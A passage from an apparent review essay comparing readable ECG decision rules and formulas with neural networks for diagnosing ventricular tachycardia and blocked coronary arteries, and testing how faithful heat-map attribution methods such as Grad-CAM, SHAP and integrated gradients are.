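| VT score | Electrophysiologists | Tachycardia only | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| WCT Formula | Computer | Tachycardia and baseline | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| WCT Formula II | Computer | Tachycardia and baseline | 89.6% | 85.1% |
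| Paired Model | Computer | Tachycardia and baseline | 89.6% | 97.0% |

The abstract also gives 75.2% as the Vereckei rule's specificity in one place, but only 36.4% fits its other figures.

The Brugada algorithm recognised 57.4% of SWCTs here, compared with 96.5% in 1991. Its sensitivity fell less, to about 91%, judging by the published accuracy. The doctors put the woman's chance of VT at one in three. A Brugada diagnosis of VT would raise that chance to 93% with the 1991 figures, but only to about 52% with the St. Louis figures. LoCoco and colleagues also report that the individual steps of the Brugada and Vereckei rules did not match their original performance.

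The VT score did best of the three, and VT was more common at higher scores. About 91% of readings with no points were SWCT. VT accounted for 57% of readings with one point, 85% with two, and 92% with three or four. The published table labels these rows "≥ 1 points" and so on, but the percentages match the study's totals only if the rows refer to exact scores. Kashou and colleagues report that in earlier research every tachycardia with four or more points was VT. In St. Louis, three of the 36 readings with exactly four points were SWCT.

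The team that built the formulas ran the study, and the three formulas in the table had an advantage because they could use the patient's old ECG, while the electrophysiologists' rules could not. A fourth formula, the Solo Model, uses only the tachycardia ECG and got 82.5% right, about the same as the VT score. The electrophysiologists' rules made the safer kind of mistake. They missed between 6% and 9% of VTs, against 15% for the WCT Formula, but they also called many SWCTs VT.

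### Easy signs and difficult diagnoses

A defender of simple features could reply that these rules failed because they depend on small measurements, and that polarity is easier to judge. The evidence supports the claim that polarity is easier. When the developers of the limb lead algorithm tested it on 528 tachycardias with confirmed diagnoses, their readers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The algorithm recognised 90.8% of SWCTs, compared with 59.5% for the Brugada algorithm, which is close to the St. Louis figure. But it found only 87.2% of VTs, compared with 94.0% for Brugada.

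Those readers were specialists, but a Brazilian study included two emergency residents among its six doctors. They applied an even simpler polarity rule to 120 tachycardias, diagnosing VT if at least two of the leads I, II, V1 and V6 pointed mainly down, including I or V6. The six disagreed on 30% of the ECGs with this rule and on 60.8% with the Brugada algorithm. However, the polarity rule was right in only 73.8% of readings, compared with 81.4% for Brugada, and missed 31% of the VTs. The residents were right about 73% of the time with either rule. The four cardiologists did better with Brugada, at about 85%, because they could use signs that the residents found hard to judge.

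These doctors could verify the feature reliably but were still wrong about one tachycardia in four. Checking that V6 points down confirms that a program has read V6 correctly, but it doesn't show whether the woman has VT.

Other evidence on doctors outside cardiology is thinner but points the same way. *Initial evaluation and management of wide-complex tachycardia* (2019), a review for emergency doctors, concludes that the stepwise rules perform poorly in practice. *Approach to the Evaluation and Management of Wide Complex Tachycardias* cites a series in which only 32% of clinicians recognised VT. *Challenging Differential Diagnosis of Paroxysmal Atrial Fibrillation Versus Monomorphic Ventricular Tachycardia*, a case report about an elderly woman, warns that the Brugada and Vereckei rules are less reliable in patients with conduction disease, an old heart attack or a pacemaker. The woman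 in the emergency department is 74, an age when all three are common.

Kashou and colleagues point out that researchers developed and tested nearly all the rules on patients who had undergone an electrophysiology study, with experts reading the ECGs away from the bedside. In 2020 they knew of one validation study with a broader mix of patients, and they doubted that anyone could test the rules prospectively in emergencies. So little is known about how well tired doctors apply the rules in an emergency.

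### The old ECG and the Mayo Clinic calculator

Comparing the tachycardia with an old ECG gives the doctor better evidence, and the comparison can be simple. Kashou and colleagues describe a 1985 study of patients who already had a bundle branch block. If the QRS complex in leads V1, II and III looked the same during the tachycardia as before it, the rhythm was nearly always SWCT. In a 1991 analysis, a change of 40° or more in the QRS axis was among the best signs of VT.

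For patients with no old ECG on file, May and colleagues suggest that software start with a model that needs only the tachycardia ECG and switch to a paired model when a baseline recording becomes available. The doctor choosing the first drug for these patients would therefore have only the weaker, single-ECG model.

Kashou and colleagues designed the Mayo Clinic VT calculator to make the comparison regardless of how well the doctor reads ECGs. The doctor copies the QRS duration and the two axes from each printout into a web page. The formula is simple, as the argument requires, but the doctor no longer has to look at the trace. If the software has measured the T-wave axis badly, or a nurse has swapped two electrodes, the formula will still give a precise-looking answer.

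A doctor could try to catch the calculator's errors by checking its most familiar input, the change in QRS axis, against the 40° cut-off. In the five worked cases that Kashou and colleagues published for the underlying model, the cut-off corrects both of the model's mistakes. The VT that the model scored at 9.9% had an axis change of 63°, and the SWCT that it scored at 54.0% had a change of 3°. But another SWCT, which the model correctly scored at 6.4%, had a change of 48°, and a doctor who followed the cut-off would have called it VT. The cut-off gets four of the five cases right and the model gets three. Five illustrations can't show which method is more accurate, but the two disagree on three of them, and the doctor can't tell from the readable inputs in which of those three the model is right.

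Some of the diagnoses used to fit the formula may also have been wrong. Only 32.1% of the tachycardias came from patients who had an electrophysiology procedure, although cardiologists made 85.6% of the diagnoses. A doctor cannot tell from the formula's four inputs whether any of those cases were mislabeled.

### A medical reason for the feature

Every measurement in the five formulas has a medical rationale. LoCoco and colleagues list ten measurements and explain the physiology behind each. For example, VT tends to change the T-wave axis because the ventricles also recharge in a different order.

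A feature can be based on correct reasoning and still do little to separate patients. According to Kashou and colleagues, many SWCTs last more than 160 ms, especially in patients with severe heart disease, abnormal electrolytes or certain heart drugs, while some VTs that use the fast fibres last less than 140 ms. Another well-reasoned sign is a slow first wave in lead II, which takes 50 ms or more to reach its peak. Its first report, in 2010, proposed it as a complete rule because the results were impressive, but later tests showed that doctors who relied on it alone would miss many VTs.

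It is also easy to find a plausible reason for a feature after the fact, and a doctor who has read only that reason would not think to look for others. LoCoco and colleagues explain that patients with VT tend to have wider QRS complexes in their ordinary rhythm because disease of the heart muscle slows conduction. This is plausible, but pacing from the ventricle also widens the QRS complex, and paced baselines were far more common among the VT patients in the 2019 Mayo Clinic data. The width of the ordinary QRS may therefore work partly by identifying people with pacemakers or defibrillators, who are more likely to have VT for reasons unrelated to the shape of the current beat.

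Knowing why a feature works is most useful for predicting where it will fail. For example, polarity fails when a supraventricular rhythm travels through an accessory pathway. A heat map does not help predict such failures. Features with a good physiological explanation may also work better in new hospitals. May and colleagues studied two hospitals and found that polarity shifts, which have a strong physiological basis, held up better across them than the direction of single leads.

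### Whether the model decides as a clinician would

A model can use a visible ECG sign differently from how a doctor does. In the Brugada algorithm, a yes to any one question is enough to diagnose ventricular tachycardia (VT). In a weighted sum, by contrast, evidence against VT can cancel evidence for it. A random forest may treat the same reversal in lead V6 differently in two patients whose other leads differ.

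The formulas also leave out much of what a doctor would consider. Independent P waves nearly prove VT, especially if the ventricles beat faster than the atria, but none of the ten measurements that LoCoco and colleagues list concerns the P wave. A doctor who sees independent P waves should overrule a low probability from any of these models. The same goes for the Vereckei rule, which Kashou and colleagues criticise because a doctor who looks only at aVR could discard a nearly certain diagnosis. The formulas also omit previous heart attacks, which were more common among the VT patients studied by May and colleagues. Kashou and colleagues plan to add heart disease to a later version of the calculator and, until then, leave doctors to allow for it themselves.

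Of the hand rules, a Bayesian one from 2000 comes closest to how a doctor weighs evidence. As Kashou and colleagues explain, the doctor starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of VT and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each sign. If the QRS complex in V6 is a single downward wave, the ratio is 50, which brings the odds to 200 to 1. A real advantage of this readable calculation is that a doctor can see the starting odds and replace them. In the emergency department where at most 12% of wide rhythms were VT, the starting odds would be about 0.14 to 1, and the same sign would give a probability of about 87%. But the multiplication treats the signs as independent, which overstates the total, and few people can do it during an emergency.

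Kashou and colleagues suggest that doctors can weigh the calculator's probability alongside a result from the Brugada algorithm or the VT score. The same problem arises here, because both the calculator and those rules respond to slow conduction through muscle. When they agree, the second result adds less evidence than its likelihood ratio implies.

A deeper difficulty is that this premise works against the conclusion. A model that weighs the evidence exactly as the doctor would is easier to follow, but the two will tend to be wrong about the same patients, and the doctor will confirm the error when checking the model's answer. Some of the eleven VTs that the polarity forest missed may be cases like this. The doctor is more likely to catch a mistake by using evidence that the model ignored, such as the P waves or the patient's history.

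### How much accuracy a simple model costs

Rudin favors interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and rejects the common assumption that they must be less accurate. When the inputs are already meaningful measurements and the data are properly prepared, Rudin argues, logistic regressions and short lists of rules often do about as well as random forests and neural networks. An interpretable model's odd weights and silly errors also make bad data easier to spot, and fixing the data can more than make up for an initial gap in accuracy. Rudin adds a theoretical argument. When data come from a limited set of patients, many different models usually fit almost equally well, and a large group of such models probably includes at least one that a person can follow.

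The VT research mostly supports this. Using polarity shifts, the logistic regression of May and colleagues matched a neural network on the same inputs, with AUCs of 0.900 and 0.901, and came close to the random forest. The older seven-feature formula, also a logistic regression, did at least as well as any of them. Logistic regression performed far worse when it received all 26 features, but choosing fewer and better ones fixed this, which is the kind of work that Rudin recommends. No study has compared these formulas with a network that reads raw voltages on the same patients, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, the simpler models lose for VT.

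Rudin's claim is strongest where people already know what to measure. A ten-second ECG contains about 60,000 voltages, and a model built on named features can use only what people have thought to extract from them. Cardiologists have had decades to find good features for VT. Heart attacks are a harder case because many patients who have one don't show the standard visible sign.

### The ST-elevation rule and blocked arteries

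In an occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a blocked coronary artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, which dies unless doctors reopen the artery quickly. For decades, doctors have relied mainly on ST elevation to decide whom to treat urgently. Under the usual rule, a patient needs an emergency procedure if the ST segment is raised by at least a set number of millimetres in neighbouring leads. This rule satisfies the first three premises about as well as any rule could. The sign is visible, injured muscle explains it, and the doctor and the computer can apply the same criterion.

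But the rule finds only about 43% of blocked arteries, according to *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026). Conditions such as an inflamed heart lining or a thickened ventricle can also raise the ST segment without a blockage. Doctors don't read the sign consistently either. In an earlier study cited by Akar's team, physicians recognised 65% of the ECGs with true ST-elevation heart attacks and often disagreed with one another.

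In *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues (2023) used statistics and expert judgement to choose 73 features from 554 candidate measurements. They trained ten types of model on patients with chest pain, excluding those whose ST-elevation heart attack was obvious before they reached hospital. The best, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.87 on 3,287 patients from two other sites, compared with 0.80 for practising clinicians and 0.75 for a commercial ECG program.

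The forest's published sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 98% come from different cut-offs. The sensitivity is the share of blocked arteries above the low-risk threshold. The specificity applies to the high-risk threshold, where sensitivity was only about 43%. The clinicians' single operating point had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 93%. The forest's advantage is clear from the AUC, but smaller than the 86% and 98% suggest when read together.

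By 2026, neural networks trained on the ECG signal itself had gone further. Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization of occlusion myocardial*, used 540,372 ECGs from Swedish emergency departments. The OMI diagnoses came from doctors who had threaded a wire into the artery, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's reading of the ECG. The network's AUC for OMI was at least 0.95 on Swedish patients not included in its training data. At a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of patients without OMI, it detected 87% of OMIs.

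The network did worse in São Paulo, where its AUC fell to 0.83. The AUC there was 0.96 for blocked arteries with ST elevation and 0.82 for those without, so the network was weakest for the patients the old rule misses. Its alarms would also be hard to act on in an unselected population. Only about 0.3% of the Swedish ECGs came from patients with OMI. In 10,000 ECGs from that population, the network would detect about 26 of 29 blocked arteries and raise about 500 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in twenty would be real.

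Direct comparisons with doctors are small or hard to interpret. Akar and colleagues gave 36 ECGs to emergency physicians and to Queen of Hearts, a commercial network that reads images of ECGs. The network detected 23 of 24 blocked arteries and raised four false alarms among the 12 other patients. The majority vote of five specialists detected 16 and raised one false alarm. The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in overall accuracy could be. The physicians had to say whether there was a blockage "causing a STEMI" (an ST-elevation heart attack), which may have led some to answer no when the ST segment was normal.

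Nani, Donazzan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction*, studied 1,490 patients in Bolzano who had suspected heart attacks without ST elevation. A smartphone program flagged 108 of them, and 91 of these had a blocked artery. It missed 27 other patients with blockages. Its sensitivity was 77% and its specificity was 99%. In a press release, the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported that the program correctly identified 84% of cases and human readers 42%. Those figures are predictive values, meaning that 84% of the patients the program flagged had a blocked artery, as did 42% of the 283 whom doctors sent for an X-ray of the coronary arteries. The doctors' pathway, which also included blood tests, found all 118 known blockages, including the 27 that the program missed. The program's benefit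 would be speed, since it gives an answer before the blood tests do.

Together, these studies refute the fourth premise for the ST-elevation rule. A doctor who insists on that simple sign will miss many blocked arteries that a network can find. The studies don't refute Rudin, because the ST-elevation rule is not the best readable model possible. It came from clinical tradition, and nobody fitted it to the state of the arteries. Gustafsson and colleagues attribute part of their network's success to its labels. On Brazilian ECGs, it detected ST-elevation heart attacks better than a network trained on human readings of Brazilian ECGs. They conclude that a model trained on human readings can at best match the best human, while one trained on what doctors found in the arteries can do better. A readable model could also be trained on those findings.

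A fair test would compare a network with a small, readable model on the same patients and labels. Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each named feature, would suit this test. The signs themselves may limit how well such a model performs. Al-Zaiti and colleagues note that the known signs of occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI) are subtle and spread over several leads, so experts who look for them often disagree. If a readable model needed dozens of these signs to match a network, a doctor who could name each one still could not check them all in an emergency.

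### What readable features are good for

A program can be wrong because its inputs are wrong or because it draws the wrong conclusion from correct inputs. Readable features mainly help doctors catch wrong inputs. If the software includes part of the T wave in the woman's QRS complex and reports 190 ms, a doctor can measure the complex and see the mistake. But if she has a VT that uses the normal fibres, the inputs are correct, so checking them won't reveal the mistake.

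Developers can do more with readable features than a doctor at the bedside, because they have time and can look at many patients at once. May and colleagues traced the collapse of their largest logistic regression to overlapping inputs, and found that six of the 26 features contributed nothing to the corresponding forest. Al-Zaiti and colleagues ranked the measurements that most affected their forest and had clinicians judge whether they made sense. Most fitted known effects of a poor blood supply. If heart rate or electrical noise had ranked highest, the developers would have had a reason to distrust the model before anyone used it on a patient.

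Developers can also audit a network that has no named features by studying its failures. A cardiologist reviewed Brazilian ECGs on which the network of Gustafsson and colleagues had been confidently wrong. All ten false alarms showed ST elevation, eight of them in a classic heart-attack pattern, which suggests that many of the reference diagnoses were wrong. Some of the ECGs on which the network missed heart attacks had other abnormalities, such as a bundle branch block, that may have caused the errors. The review shows which kinds of ECG the network is likely to get wrong, but not which part of the signal it used.

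When a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, the readable one is the better choice because a doctor can easily check its inputs. This seems to be the case for VT when both models use measured features. A doctor can also apply a polarity rule without a computer, although the Brazilian results suggest that the rule will miss more VTs than an expert would.

None of this tells a doctor how much to trust an answer, which depends on how often such answers are correct in similar patients. Kashou and colleagues make this criticism of the stepwise rules. A doctor who diagnoses VT at one step usually doesn't know that step's likelihood ratio, so they can't tell whether the diagnosis is nearly certain or barely better than a guess. The woman's reversed V6 is easy to see, but her doctor would also need to know how often patients with a reversed V6 turned out to have SWCT.

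## Heat maps and feature scores computed after the prediction

A program that compares QRS polarity can print which lead reversed. A neural network that takes in raw voltages has no such feature to print, so its developers usually run a second calculation after the prediction and show the result as colour on the trace. In a weighted sum, each measurement's contribution can be calculated from its weight and a reference value. By contrast, a network passes its inputs through many layers of multiplication and thresholds, and researchers have devised many ways to divide the final score among the inputs, which often give different results for the same ECG.

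### A heartbeat with three segments

A simple formula shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose a beat has a P wave of height *p* = 1, a QRS complex of height *q* = 3 and a T wave of height *t* = 2, in arbitrary units, and a program scores it for VT as *s* = 2*q* + *qt* − *p*. A taller QRS raises the score, a taller T wave raises it more when the QRS is also tall, and a taller P wave lowers it. This beat scores 6 + 6 − 1 = 11.

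Many methods start from the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. Here the gradient is −1 for the P wave, 2 + *t* = 4 for the QRS and *q* = 3 for the T wave. A saliency map shows the absolute values of these numbers.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is the most popular method for ECGs, according to Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*. It uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds several series of intermediate values, each rising where the network has found some pattern in the trace. If *A*ₖ(τ) is the value of series *k* at time τ, the map is

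*M*(τ) = max(0, Σₖ *a*ₖ*A*ₖ(τ)),

where *a*ₖ is the gradient of the score with respect to series *k*, averaged over all times. Suppose the last layer for the toy beat holds a single series that copies the three heights. Its weight is the average of −1, 4 and 3, which is 2, so the map gives the P wave 2, the QRS 6 and the T wave 4. The P wave lowered the score, but the map shows it as evidence for VT, because Grad-CAM applies one weight to the whole series.

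Grad-CAM can also fail to show which lead influenced the prediction. Many ECG networks slide their filters along time only, so the map is a single row for all leads, as in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Estimation of Demographic and Anthropometric Features from Electrocardiograms*. A doctor looking at the woman's ECG would see colour at one moment of the beat but couldn't tell whether it came from V6.

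Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the actual ECG *x*. The score for input *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα,

which is the distance the input has moved, multiplied by its average gradient along the way. The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the network's output for this ECG and its output for the baseline. From a flat line, the average gradients in the toy beat are −1, 3 and 1.5, so the P wave scores −1, the QRS 9 and the T wave 3, and the total is 11.

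But a flat line is an odd baseline for a heartbeat. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) point out that no living heart produces one, and that cardiologists look for departures from a normal trace. They use the person's resting ECG as the baseline and shift it to line up with the recording, since a baseline that starts at a different point in the beat would create false differences. If the baseline in the toy example is an ordinary beat with heights of 1, 2 and 1, the scores become 0, 3.5 and 2.5, and the P wave scores 0 because it matches the baseline.

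### Changing the input

Other methods alter the input and measure how the program's output changes. In occlusion, the software blanks out one lead or segment and records the change in the score. In the toy example, flattening the P wave raises the score by 1, flattening the QRS lowers it by 12, and flattening the T wave lowers it by 6. Together these changes make a net fall of 17, although the score was only 11, because the term *qt* vanishes when either the QRS or the T wave is flattened and is therefore counted twice.

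PMcardio, an app sold to clinicians, uses occlusion in its display. According to *ECGxplain™* (2025), a description by the app's maker, Powerful Medical, the display shades the more important parts of a positive ECG in darker blue and gives each lead an influence score, which the software calculates by removing that lead. The description doesn't name the shading method.

Removing leads one at a time can mislead when they carry the same information, as the six limb leads largely do. Suppose a program adds 6 to its score if either lead II or lead III has reversed, and both have. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an influence of zero.

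SHAP avoids this by borrowing the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a payout among players. The software considers every possible order of adding the inputs and averages what each one contributes when it joins:

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × [*F*(*S* with *i*) − *F*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs and *n* is the number of inputs. Leads II and III now get 3 each. In the toy beat, the QRS adds 6 if it joins before the T wave and 12 if it joins after, so it scores 9. The T wave scores 3 and the P wave −1. Three segments need only eight versions of the beat and twelve leads need 4,096, but a full ECG has about 60,000 voltages, so SHAP software has to approximate.

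LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also makes altered copies of the input. It then fits a weighted sum to the program's outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. If each missing segment halves how much a copy counts, the fitted weights for the toy beat are −1, 10 and 4. The fitted sum for the original beat is about 10.3 instead of 11, because no weighted sum can reproduce the term *qt* exactly.

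| Method | P wave | QRS complex | T wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, flat baseline | −1 | 9 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, ordinary beat as baseline | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Occlusion | −1 | 12 | 6 |
| LIME | −1 | 10 | 4 |
| SHAP, flat baseline | −1 | 9 | 3 |

Every method gives the QRS the highest score, so the heat maps would look much alike. But the T wave's score ranges from a third to three quarters of the QRS's, and the P wave counts for VT, against it or not at all, depending on the method. The scores differ because each method measures something slightly different about the same formula, not because of arithmetical mistakes. Nobody can read the formula of a real network, so researchers need indirect tests.

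### Ninety networks from one hospital

The most thorough tests on ECGs come from *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, March 2026). The team took 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht and reduced each to one averaged beat in eight leads. For each of nine diagnoses, including atrial fibrillation and both bundle branch blocks, they trained ten copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting weights. All ninety networks were accurate, with an average AUC above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The team then applied 12 attribution methods to ECGs from 250 patients held out of training, producing more than 1.5 million maps.

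Arends and colleagues first measured how well the methods agreed. Two closely related variants of integrated gradients gave nearly identical maps, with a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 none. Correlations between methods from different mathematical families were low throughout, and those within the Grad-CAM family were mostly below 0.10. Disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and the researchers treat these figures as a description of the methods, not a test of faithfulness. A doctor who sees one map should still know that another method would probably have coloured the trace differently.

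A second comparison used the ten copies of each network. They had learned the same task from the same data, so a stable method should produce similar maps for all of them. For most methods the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy versions of the ECG, had the highest at 0.82, and Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM, had the lowest at 0.29. Even for normal rhythm, where few parts of the beat should matter, the average over all methods was only 0.57.

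Despite these low correlations, two different maps could both be faithful, because equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of the beat. Each map would then describe one copy of the network and show little about the disease. If a developer retrained the woman's program overnight, her doctor might see the colour move to another wave while the probability of VT stayed at 90%.

The third test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. A faithful map should change beyond recognition, because the network has lost what it learned. In earlier work on images, some methods' maps hardly changed. In Utrecht, the correlation with the original map fell within the first three steps for every method, as quickly as the network's accuracy did, and for most methods it ended near zero. For saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation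 (a gradient method that keeps only positive signals), it did not fall quite that far, so part of what their maps show must come from the ECG itself or the design of the network. Arends and colleagues ran this test on only one network, for atrial fibrillation.

In the last test, they altered the parts of the ECG each method marked as most important. They replaced the top 1% of points with values interpolated from their neighbours plus random noise, and repeated this 30 times, until 30% of the input had changed. If a method had found what the network used, accuracy should have dropped sharply. The AUC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad, which is no better than chance, and to about 0.65 for saliency and two other methods. Most of the rest ended near 0.75. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the network performed almost as well without the parts Grad-CAM had highlighted.

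SmoothGrad was the most stable method and the best at finding points that affected the prediction, but its maps also kept some of their pattern when the network had learned nothing useful. All three results could be explained if SmoothGrad tends to mark steep or sharp parts of the trace, because its maps would then look alike for any network, and damaging those parts would worsen any network's predictions.

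The alteration test may also favour gradient methods. It adds noise to the ECG, and these methods rank points by how strongly the output reacts to small changes, which is close to ranking them by how much harm noise would do. The main text gives no figure for altering 30% of the points at random, so it's hard to tell how much of each fall comes from the noise itself rather than the choice of points. Gumpfer and colleagues left such tests out of their study because an altered heartbeat no longer resembles a real one, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone.

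The results come from one hospital and one network design. Arends and colleagues chose common diagnoses that software classifies easily, and VT was not among them. Averaging the beats also removed the irregular timing that doctors use to recognise atrial fibrillation. The ranking of the methods could change in another setting, but the instability would probably remain, since it appeared in all nine diagnoses.

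### Tests with a known answer

Wagner and colleagues tested attribution methods on a task where the right answer is fairly clear. They trained networks to measure the height of one wave, such as the P wave, in each lead, so a good map for the P wave in V1 should highlight the P wave in V1. They applied four methods to each combination of two network designs and three waves. One of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. This method, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients tended to put most weight on the tall R wave, whichever wave the network was measuring.

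According to the paper's text, only saliency gave the correct wave the most weight in all six, but a caption says that all four methods favoured the QRS complex. The test isn't perfect, because a network could sensibly use the R wave as a landmark for finding the other waves, but Grad-CAM's failure matches its result in Utrecht.

Yet Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, compared eleven methods and found that Grad-CAM was the best by a large margin. The choice of measures probably explains much of the contradiction. Two of their three measures, the localisation score and the pointing game, usually check whether the colour falls in a region that people have marked as correct. Only the third, the degradation score, resembles the alteration test. A broad band of colour around an abnormal beat can score well on the first two without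 showing which detail the network used.

In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues trained a network to predict ECG intervals and heights. They asked medical experts to judge heat maps from nine explanation methods and also ran a perturbation test. They found that no method was consistently best, although some were clearly worse than the others.

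### Maps that follow the height of the trace

The July 2026 evaluation by Gumpfer and colleagues explains why many maps favour the R wave. Several popular methods multiply the gradient by the height of the signal, or by its distance from a baseline, so a tall wave scores highly almost automatically. In the toy beat, multiplying the gradient by height changes the scores from −1, 4 and 3 to −1, 12 and 6. Across the evaluation's four conditions, the rank correlation between a point's score and its height averaged 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.67 for LRP-ε, a common form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

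The variants that worked better on ECGs use the signal's sign but not its height. All three waves in the toy beat point up, so the scores return to −1, 4 and 3.

To compare conditions fairly, Gumpfer and colleagues rescaled each method's share of colour inside the guideline region, so that random colouring scores 0% and a perfect match scores 100%:

normalised coverage = (coverage − random coverage) / (100 − random coverage) × 100.

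LRP-ε scored 95.6% for right bundle branch block but −54.0% for ischaemia, where the negative score means that it avoided the ST segment. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random colouring for at least one condition, and ischaemia was the worst condition for 12 of the 13. These failures can be missed in an average: DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, ranked sixth by its average score but second to last by its worst condition. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their worst result because a hospital chooses a method once and then uses it for every condition.

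For ischaemia, the sign-adjusted form of LRP-ε put most of its score on the ST segment, while the ordinary form put very little there, although the network and the recordings were the same. This difference shows, without a faithfulness test, that the two methods can't describe the network equally well, unless they measure different things, as the methods in the toy example do. In that case, a doctor would need to know which quantity the colours represent, and heat maps rarely include that information.

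Their study covered only correct positive results, one network design and gradient-based methods. Its guideline regions mark the right time in the beat but not the right lead, so colour on the ST segment of an irrelevant lead still counts as a success.

The table combines results from the three sets of tests. The figures for Gumpfer and colleagues are each method's normalised coverage for the condition on which it scored lowest.

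| Method | Correct wave in all six experiments (Wagner and colleagues) | Map after randomising the weights (Arends and colleagues) | AUC after altering 30% of the input (Arends and colleagues) | Worst condition (Gumpfer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | No | Correlation near zero | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | No | Correlation near zero | Not given separately | −14.6% |
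| Saliency (plain gradient) | Yes | Some correlation left | About 0.65 | −8.6% |
| SmoothGrad | Not tested | Some correlation left | About 0.50 | −2.9% |

None of the four has a clean record. A developer could justify choosing saliency with the first column and rejecting it with the second.

### Maps that match the textbook

Many studies report that heat maps agree with what cardiologists look for, and some of this evidence is good. *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Bender, Beinecke and colleagues, 2022) applied integrated gradients to a network that other researchers had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. The study averaged the resulting scores over 200 Chinese patients with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 healthy people. For both conditions, lead V1 separated patients from healthy people most clearly, which fits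 clinical advice. The results were similar on German recordings.

The method's bias toward tall waves could explain the high scores on the QRS complex, but it can't easily explain why the low P wave had strongly negative scores for atrial fibrillation in healthy people. Atrial fibrillation has no P waves, so the network had apparently learned that a P wave is evidence against it.

Wagner and colleagues averaged saliency maps over the 100 ECGs that their network scored highest for each condition. For old heart attacks, the maps highlighted the Q waves or the start of the QRS complex in the leads that cardiologists use to locate the damage. For a thickened left ventricle, they highlighted the tall R waves in V5, V1 and V6. The team then checked the result without heat maps. They collected ECGs with a named feature, such as a QRS wider than 120 ms, and found the direction in the network's internal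 values that separated these from other ECGs. They then tested whether a small step in that direction raised the score for a disease. A step towards a wide QRS raised the score for left bundle branch block, and a step towards abnormal Q waves raised it for heart attacks, in both network designs and across repeated training runs.

Saliency maps also contained information missing from the network's labels. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to recognise heart attacks in general, then sorted its maps into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the location of the damage, at the front or the bottom of the heart, in 90% of cases. Sorting the ECGs gave 75%, and sorting the network's internal values gave 61%, slightly worse than assigning every case to the bottom. The 90% is a best case, because the team used the known locations to choose the sorting method.

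Other matches are weaker evidence. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the abnormal extra pathway that can cause an SWCT, using 8,842 ECGs simulated from a computer model of one healthy person's heart. The heat maps fitted the known spread of the electrical wave and highlighted lead V2, as an earlier simulation study had. But the researchers made maps only for correct predictions, so the maps can't show which parts of the ECG the network relies on when it is wrong.

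Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) report in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* that 61.4% of the attribution fell on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P wave and 14.2% on the T wave. They describe this as a precise match for how cardiologists read an ECG. But a control heat map by Gumpfer and colleagues, coloured only by the height of the trace and independently of the network, put a similar share on the QRS region in right bundle branch block. The data and conditions differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Fatima and colleagues went further than most by also testing faithfulness and the effect of noise.

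Feature scores for models with named inputs are easier to interpret than heat maps, because "QRS duration" is less ambiguous than a patch of red. Getnet and colleagues describe a study that compared SHAP and LIME scores with the features cardiologists use to diagnose conduction disorders. The agreement was strong, and the methods also identified informative features that were not on the cardiologists' list. But the scores divide credit between overlapping features, as SHAP did with leads II and III, so a feature can rank low only because it has a near-duplicate.

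A heat map can match the textbook without being faithful to the network, because both tend to emphasise the tall and distinctive parts of the beat. The network may also use a different property of the part that the map marks. Arends and colleagues note that attribution methods score each point separately, while many diagnoses depend on combinations. For example, ST elevation in V2 and V3 can be normal, but is worrying when other leads show matching changes. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that if every method marked the same region and the guidelines didn't mention it, nobody could tell whether the network was using a shortcut or the methods shared a bias.

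The averaged maps and the test of named features are therefore better evidence than a good-looking example, because they cover many patients and agree with each other. They support a claim about the network in general, but Wagner and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a single map helps a doctor with an individual patient.

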